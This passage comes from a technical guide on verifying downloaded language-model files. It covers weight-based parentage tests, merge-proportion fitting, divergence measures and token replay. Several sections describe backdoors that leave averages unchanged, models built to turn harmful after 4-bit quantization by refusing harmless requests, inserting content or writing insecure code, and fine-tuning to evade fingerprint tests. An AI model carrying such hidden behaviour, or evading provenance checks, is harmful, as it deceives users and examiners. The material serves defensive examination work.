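When the changes are unrelated and equal in length, the two scores are 0 and 0.71. The test selects the model with the lower score as the parent, and this choice is correct whenever ρ is less than λ/2.

Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language models from 16 families. The average score was 0.02 from the parent and 0.55 from the child, and with one witness the test got 95.3% of the directions right. The ground-truth labels come largely from what publishers declared on Hugging Face, so they are weaker than those in the modelDNA benchmark.

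Some of the failures may be due more to incorrect parent labels than to the test. Three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B from different uploaders had changes with cosine similarities of 0.9999 or more. Independent training runs are unlikely to produce such similar changes. The simplest explanation is that all three started from the same intermediate model, such as the official chat version, and changed it very little. The declared base would then be a grandparent, and most of the residual would come from the intermediate model's training.

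The researchers also quantized every model in three families to 8 bits, with one scale per tensor. The test still found all three original bases. It got 423 of 436 directions right (97.0%) with one witness, and all 37 parent–child pairs right when averaged over all available witnesses.

In a second test, they quantized only the child, which is closer to an examiner's situation. Accuracy with one witness rose from 752 correct out of 800 to 794, and no correct answer became wrong. Quantization makes the child's difference from its parent longer, mostly in directions unrelated to the witness. For example, suppose the child's changes are a tenth as long as the witness's and have a cosine similarity of 0.06 with them. The scores are 0.06 from the parent and 0.04 from the child, so the test wrongly picks the child as the parent. If quantization adds an unrelated error five times as long as the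 child's changes, the scores become 0.01 and 0.45, and the test picks correctly.

The improvement therefore comes from detecting the rounding, not the training. A quantized copy of the parent with no further training would also look like a child. The result is still useful to an examiner because it supports the claim that the quantized file came from the full-precision one and not the reverse. It does not show whether anything else changed.

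An 8-bit format with one scale per tensor can be coarser than its bit width suggests. If a tensor's largest weight lies 20 standard deviations from zero, the quantization step is 20/127, or 0.16 standard deviations, which is larger than a typical Q5_K step. The test may therefore also work on some GGUF types, but Li and colleagues did not try it on those types, or on GPTQ or AWQ. They list adversarial tampering among the settings they have not validated.

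They also merged pairs of fine-tunes that shared a base. With one witness, the test placed about 97% of TIES merges and 96% of slerp merges below the base. The test does not identify which models were merged.

### Comparing computations instead of weights

When software cannot unpack a file's weights, an examiner can still run the model and record its internal states. Tang and colleagues gave each model 200 short texts and recorded its state after every layer. From these, they calculated how strongly each layer changes the state, how that change differs from the previous layer's, and how far the state has moved since the start. They call the result a trajectory fingerprint. Two models count as related if their fingerprints have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5.

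In the main test, the method separated all 98 related pairs from all 672 unrelated ones, with average scores of 0.887 and 0.248 respectively. GPTQ copies of three models scored between 0.83 and 0.92 against their full-precision originals. EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of three models, scored 0.80 to 0.81 against each of them. Those scores are far enough above 0.5 to establish a relationship, but three copies and one merge are a small sample to generalise from.

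The trajectory score is a poor measure of how much somebody changed a model. CodeLlama-7B was heavily retrained from Llama-2-7B, and the cosine similarity of their weights fell to 0.53, but it still scored 0.999 against Llama-2-7B. GPTQ lowered the score much further, even though it tries to preserve a layer's outputs. The comparison is loose because the models come from different families, but an examiner could not use the score to rank files by how suspicious they are. A score of 0.80 against each parent also doesn't show the proportions of a merge.

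Tang and colleagues tested one kind of deliberate evasion. They fine-tuned two models to lower their trajectory scores, using texts the attacker had chosen. The scores on those texts fell towards −1, while the scores on the owner's private texts stayed above 0.5. The examiner therefore has to keep the test texts secret. The researchers tried only to hide the models' parentage and did not train them to behave harmfully.

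### Recovering a merge's proportions

A merge can match several parents at once, so the useful question is how much of each it contains. Bin Adil and Aamir answer it from the same samples. Most merging methods combine the parents weight by weight, so a sample of the merge is the same mixture of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

Here y is the merge's sample, each x is a candidate's sample at the same positions, and each α is a proportion. Least squares finds the proportions that minimize the squared difference between y and the mixture of candidates. TIES and DARE follow the equation only on average, so their changes to individual weights end up in the remainder, the part of y that the best mixture does not reproduce.

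When the researchers solved the equation directly, they got noise. Fine-tunes of the same base are so similar that the candidates' samples are nearly identical lists of numbers. The proportions can be worked out only from the differences between candidates, and an error that is tiny compared with the base can be as large as those differences.

Requiring the proportions to sum to one removes the base from the problem. The examiner can then subtract one candidate, x₀, from everything:

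y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

If x₀ is the shared base, the terms in brackets are task vectors, which usually point in very different directions. In the families that Li and colleagues measured, the median cosine similarity between two fine-tunes' changes from the base was 0.0006. Each proportion is therefore fitted to a distinct pattern of weight changes.

In a small example, parent A has the weights 0.131, 0.047 and −0.012, and parent B has 0.133, 0.046 and −0.015. Their merge has 0.1325, 0.04625 and −0.01425. Subtracting A's weights from the merge's leaves 0.0015, −0.00075 and −0.00225, and subtracting them from B's leaves 0.002, −0.001 and −0.003. Each difference for the merge is 0.75 times the one for B, so the merge is 75% B and 25% A.

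The constraint holds for averaging, and for task arithmetic if the base is included among the candidates. A linear merge whose declared proportions sum to 0.9 violates it, and would leave a large remainder even if the publisher had described the file correctly.

Almost any mixture of a model's relatives resembles it, so a good fit alone does not show that the model is a merge. The tool therefore takes the difference that the best single parent leaves unexplained and measures how much of it the mixture explains. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge with later fine-tuning scores about 0.4. An ordinary fine-tune still scores about 0.25, because a second candidate parent always explains a little by chance. The tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above.

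### Three merges with public histories

The first test was a slerp of two Mistral fine-tunes. The merge's model card, Hugging Face's *NeuralPipe-7B*, gives the recipe. The attention and feed-forward tensors follow the same pair of opposite curves as in the earlier slerp example, and all other tensors are mixed evenly.

Bin Adil and Aamir fitted each layer separately and recovered the attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and a maximum error of 0.048. The correlation for the feed-forward curve was 0.970, and the only visible error was in the first layer, where the two parents are so alike that no method could tell their shares apart.

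The fit to the whole model gave proportions of 0.644 and 0.356 and removed 78% of the remainder, which was enough for a merge verdict. Those proportions are not in the recipe, where both published curves average exactly 0.5 over the layers. Least squares gives more influence to the layers where the parents differ most, so when the proportions vary by layer, a single figure for the whole model can differ substantially from the declared one. The tool also warned that the norm weights followed a different mixture from the rest. The recipe explains this difference, but an examiner without it might suspect that somebody had replaced the norms.

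Monarch-7B was a harder test. Its Hugging Face page describes a dare_ties merge of three related models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, each within 0.011 of the listed value. It gave −0.01 for the base, close to the correct value of zero.

This accuracy is surprising because the changes in two of the parents have a correlation of 0.987, which makes the uncertainty in their shares about six times as large as it would be for unrelated parents. The tool warned about this, but the sample was evidently large enough to keep the estimates accurate.

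Even so, the tool returned "ambiguous" instead of "merge". The mixture removed only 21.9% of the remainder, less than is typical for an ordinary fine-tune. DARE had added random noise about as large as the task vectors, and no choice of proportions can reproduce that noise. Bin Adil and Aamir did not lower the threshold, because doing so would label some ordinary fine-tunes as merges. Monarch's recipe records a random seed, so an examiner could try repeating the merge exactly.

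The result for AlphaMonarch-7B depended heavily on the list of candidates. When the list contained Monarch-7B and two unrelated models, the fit gave Monarch a share of 1.000 and the tool reported a single parent. When the list contained older ancestors but not Monarch, the fit divided the shares among them, with one receiving 0.44. The tool did not report a merge, but a reader could easily mistake these shares for the proportions of a merge, when they describe how much the model resembles each ancestor.

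Even the share of 1.000 does not prove that Monarch is the immediate parent, which is how Bin Adil and Aamir describe it. *AlphaMonarch-7B* (2024), a page on the hosting site Featherless, lists NeuralMonarch-7B as the parent. If NeuralMonarch is a light fine-tune of Monarch, the fit would look almost the same. The page is a secondary source, but it illustrates why the search for candidates should continue after a perfect fit.

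### What an unexplained remainder can mean

An undeclared edit would show up in the remainder, but so would anything else that the candidates cannot explain. The patterns in this table follow from how each cause works, and nobody has tested the whole set on merges with planted edits.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization of the merge | Noise of the size that the type's step predicts | Merge the declared parents, quantize the result and compare |
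| DARE | A few large values that follow the parents' own changes | Repeat the merge with the recorded seed |
| Proportions that vary | Large for the whole model, small when each layer has its own fit | Fit layers and tensor types separately |
| A missing parent | Resembles another model's task vector | Add candidates from the same family |
| Fine-tuning after the merge | Spread over many layers and unrelated to the parents' changes | Ask for the unmerged or intermediate checkpoints |
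| A deliberate edit | Concentrated in a few tensors, or identical in form to fine-tuning | Compare individual tensors with a rebuild |

Quantizing a merged model would be enough to stop the test from identifying it as a merge. If an even mixture of two unrelated fine-tunes, each differing from the base by 2%, were quantized to Q4_K, the rounding error would be about 8%. With half a million sampled weights, the estimated mixing proportions should still be accurate to within about 0.01. But fitting the mixture would reduce the remainder by only about 1.5%, because nearly all of it is rounding error. NeuralPipe's model card links to GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ copies, and many users will have one of those instead of the full-precision merge that the researchers tested.

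A small remainder could also contain an edit. NeuralPipe's best whole-model mixture had a cosine similarity of 0.99996 to the real file, leaving a remainder of 0.9% of the weights' length. An edit that moved 0.02% of the weights by 0.27 standard deviations, the smallest amount that Liu and Tsai could reliably detect in a Q4_K tensor, has a length of about 0.4% of the weights' length. In a model with seven billion weights, such an edit would change 1.4 million weights and lower the cosine similarity from 0.99996 to 0.99995.

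## Comparing outputs when the weights cannot decide

A weight comparison can be inconclusive. The examiner may not have the publisher's conversion settings, or may find leftover differences that rounding and an edit would explain equally well. Even if a checkpoint rebuilt from the source model matches the published one, the match does not show that the source model is safe, because a faithful conversion carries over whatever was in it, including harmful behaviour that appears only after quantization.

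Small changes to the weights can also visibly affect a model's output. The targeted edit that passed all of Liu and Tsai's weight thresholds changed the model's next word on two of the three prompts they tried. After the edit, the model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". To catch such changes, the examiner has to run the file and compare its outputs with those of a trusted model.

### Perplexity and divergence

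A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends only on the probability p of the token that actually comes next in a test text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the probabilities of two models. If p is a token's probability at full precision and q is its probability after quantization, the divergence at one position in the text is

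KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

It is zero when the two models agree completely. Suppose a text begins "The soup is" and only three words can follow.

| Next word | Full precision (p) | Quantized (q) | p × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.33 |
| salty | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.11 |

The divergence is 0.22. If the text continues with "hot", both models have a perplexity of 1/0.6, or 1.67, at this position, so perplexity does not reflect the change.

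llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the guide to the program's measuring tool, gives both measures for Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text. These figures are for files made without an importance matrix, using an older release.

| Type | Increase in perplexity | Average KL divergence | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.04% | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| Q6_K | 0.35% | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| Q4_K_M | 2.8% | 0.031 | 91.9% |
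| Q2_K | 56% | 0.445 | 71.1% |

Divergence caused by legitimate quantization varies too much for one limit to suit every file. Llama 2 7B had an average divergence of only 0.013 in Q4_K_M, less than half of Llama 3's. An importance matrix lowered Llama 3's Q2_K divergence from 0.445 to about 0.33. Divergence also depends on the test text. In *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark*, localbench attributes its unusually high divergences to longer inputs taken from real use, which are harder for quantized models than Wikipedia articles.

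The measuring tool adds a little divergence because it compresses the reference model's stored outputs. The unquantized F16 file scored 0.00055 against its own stored outputs, which is a large part of the divergence measured for Q8_0. By contrast, a separate comparison of BF16 and F16 copies gave 0.000025. The examiner should therefore compare the suspect file with a copy of the same model and type that is known to be genuine, using the same text and tool.

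### What an average leaves out

A backdoor can leave these averages almost unchanged. In a text of 300,000 tokens, one prediction with a divergence of 10 raises the average by 0.00003, about a seventh of the statistical uncertainty that llama.cpp reports for the Q4_K_M average. If the trigger never appears in the text, the behaviour it sets off does not affect the average.

Checking the worst predictions instead of the average has a different problem, because quantization alone causes some large errors. In the Q4_K_M copy of Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct token was at least 56 percentage points lower than in the original at about one position in a thousand, and the largest drop was 98.7 points. Even the Q6_K copy had a drop of 68 points.

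A close rebuild should make most of the same mistakes as the suspect file, so comparing the two would leave fewer mistakes to investigate. The comparison still would not show how the suspect file behaves on inputs the examiner never tried.

### Replaying tokens with a shared seed

Token-DiFR examines the tokens a model chooses. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to check whether a company is running the model it advertises, but an examiner can also use it on a downloaded file.

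Models usually choose tokens with some randomness. The model gives each candidate a score, called a logit. The software adds a random number to each logit, scaled by a setting called the temperature, and picks the candidate with the highest total. A seed fixes the random numbers, so two runs with the same model, settings and seed should nearly always pick the same tokens. The test has five steps:

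1. Generate text with the suspect model, using a known seed.
2. Feed the finished text to a trusted reference model and record its logits at every position.
3. Add the same random numbers and find the token the reference would have picked.
4. Subtract the reference's total for the suspect's token from its total for its own pick.
5. Average these differences over many tokens and compare the result with honest runs.

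For example, suppose the reference's totals are 2.4 for "hot" and 2.3 for "cold". If the suspect picked "hot", the difference is zero. If it picked "cold", the difference is 0.1, a near tie that small arithmetic errors could explain. A token with a total of 0.4 would give a difference of 2.0, which is much harder to explain that way.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and collected about a million tokens for each setup. With matching settings, over 98% of tokens were identical. The test separated 4-bit copies from full-precision models almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999.

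The result depends on which runs count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching software changed the outputs about as much as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits. The researchers left the runs with different software out of their main baseline. An examiner can avoid this problem by running both models in the same software on the same hardware.

The test also caps large differences so that a few outliers do not dominate the average. This helps to detect quantization, which affects many tokens slightly, but it could hide a fault that affects a few tokens severely. One experiment simulated a bug that replaced 1% of token choices with a random pick from the two most likely tokens. The average did not reveal this bug in Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest runs came from several hardware setups. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large differences worked better.

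### A baseline at the same precision

Token-DiFR treats undeclared quantization as a fault, so a full-precision reference is the wrong one for a file openly labeled as 4-bit. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this with models designed to become harmful after quantization. Even benign 4-bit models looked adversarial when compared with a trusted full-precision reference.

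The researchers then compared each 4-bit model with a baseline at the same precision. This removed the effect of quantization and left the effect of changes to the underlying weights. The test now produced no false positives and flagged every adversarial checkpoint they tried.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Phi-2 and StarCoderBase-1B as base models. They covered two 4-bit formats, NF4 and FP4, from the quantization library bitsandbytes. The adversarial models refused harmless requests, inserted chosen content into their answers or wrote insecure code.

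This sample is narrow. All three base models are small, both formats come from one library, and one training method produced all the adversarial checkpoints. It includes no GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ files. Three models in two formats give only six combinations. If each supplied one independent honest copy, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39% (at 95% confidence).

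The baseline must also come from a trustworthy source. If it is quantized from the suspect's own source model, it could reproduce the harmful behaviour, and its outputs would then match the suspect's. If the claimed base is itself malicious and no clean version exists, the examiner has nothing suitable to compare with. The test might also flag a harmless fine-tune, because it responds to changed weights.

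### Honest builds that look like sabotage

A file can fail badly even if no one has altered it. In *Broken on Arrival*, Aditi Patodiya tested 327 GGUF files, 305 of them from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Patodiya ran each file on 15 short programming tasks, then ran the suspicious ones on a full set of 164. Seven official files solved six tasks or fewer, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked.

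Some of the failures looked deliberate. When asked for a function to measure the length of a string, the Q3_K_M version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of its purpose, but left out the code to compute the length. An examiner might well suspect that someone had trained the model to withhold answers.

The rebuilds described earlier covered five of these seven files, and every tensor matched. One match required storing 32 tensors at the lower precision found in the published file. The five files were faithful conversions, even though they did not work. Adding an importance matrix fixed most of the Qwen files.

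| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Perplexity without a matrix | Tasks solved without a matrix | Tasks solved with a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 66,391 | 0 of 164 | 104 to 113 |
| Q3_K_S | 920 | 0 of 164 | 13 to 30 |
| Q3_K_M | 333 | 0 of 164 | 76 to 89 |
| Q3_K_L | 373 | 0 of 164 | 77 to 86 |

The full-precision model had a perplexity of 11.5, so perplexity alone would have been enough to detect all four failures, but not to tell a poor recipe from a damaged file. Perplexity is also only a rough guide to usefulness. One Q3_K_M build made with a matrix still had about six times the full-precision perplexity but solved 76 tasks.

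The first version of the paper wrongly reported the official files as defective conversions because it compared them with bartowski's builds, which had the same model and quantization type but were made with an importance matrix. Even a comparison with files made the same way gives no general rule about which files will work, since the same types without a matrix still worked for the 1.5B version of the model.

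Two files from another publisher failed because they lacked a chat template. Ollama used a generic one instead, and the models ran on into invented conversation. With the correct template, their scores rose from 16 and 18 tasks to 98 and 101. Patodiya's scoring program had also marked one task as failed for every file because its checks could time out. An examiner should check the template and the test software before blaming the weights.

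The study tested only Python programming, so its count of seven says little about failures at other tasks.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Publishers often support a claim of "negligible loss" with two similar test scores, but similar scores can hide many changed answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared GPTQ and AWQ copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 school mathematics problems. Their average scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points. But on 9.1% of the problems only GPTQ was right, and on another 8.5% only AWQ was right.

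To certify that two models are equivalent, the examiner first declares a margin, such as two percentage points. The test must then show that the difference in accuracy is smaller than the margin. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because a small test may be unable to detect one. For a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of certifying two models that are truly equal, the number of questions needed is

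n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m]²

where m is the margin and d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, d is typically 0.14 for a compressed model and its original. A two-point margin then requires 2,164 questions, and a one-point margin requires 8,656. The mathematics comparison needed 2,730 questions because its models disagreed more often.

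Singh also examined 16 published claims of equivalence. None had a numerical margin declared in advance, and none included the individual answers from its tests. An examiner can rarely check such a claim without rerunning the tests.

A valid certificate would still cover only average accuracy on questions like those in the test. A file that lost one point of accuracy could pass if the margin were two points. A backdoor might not lower the score if its trigger never appeared in the questions.

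The examiner can instead count harmful answers. If n randomly chosen inputs produce none, the true rate among inputs of that kind is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 2,164 inputs, that limit is 0.14%. This limit does not apply to inputs an attacker chooses, because those are not random.

*Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) specifies the population its guarantees cover. One experiment certifies tiny models, with 9,472 weights each, on a defined set of about 34 billion inputs. The guarantee limits the average prediction error over that set. Misbehavior on just one of those inputs would barely change the average, so the certificate could still be valid.
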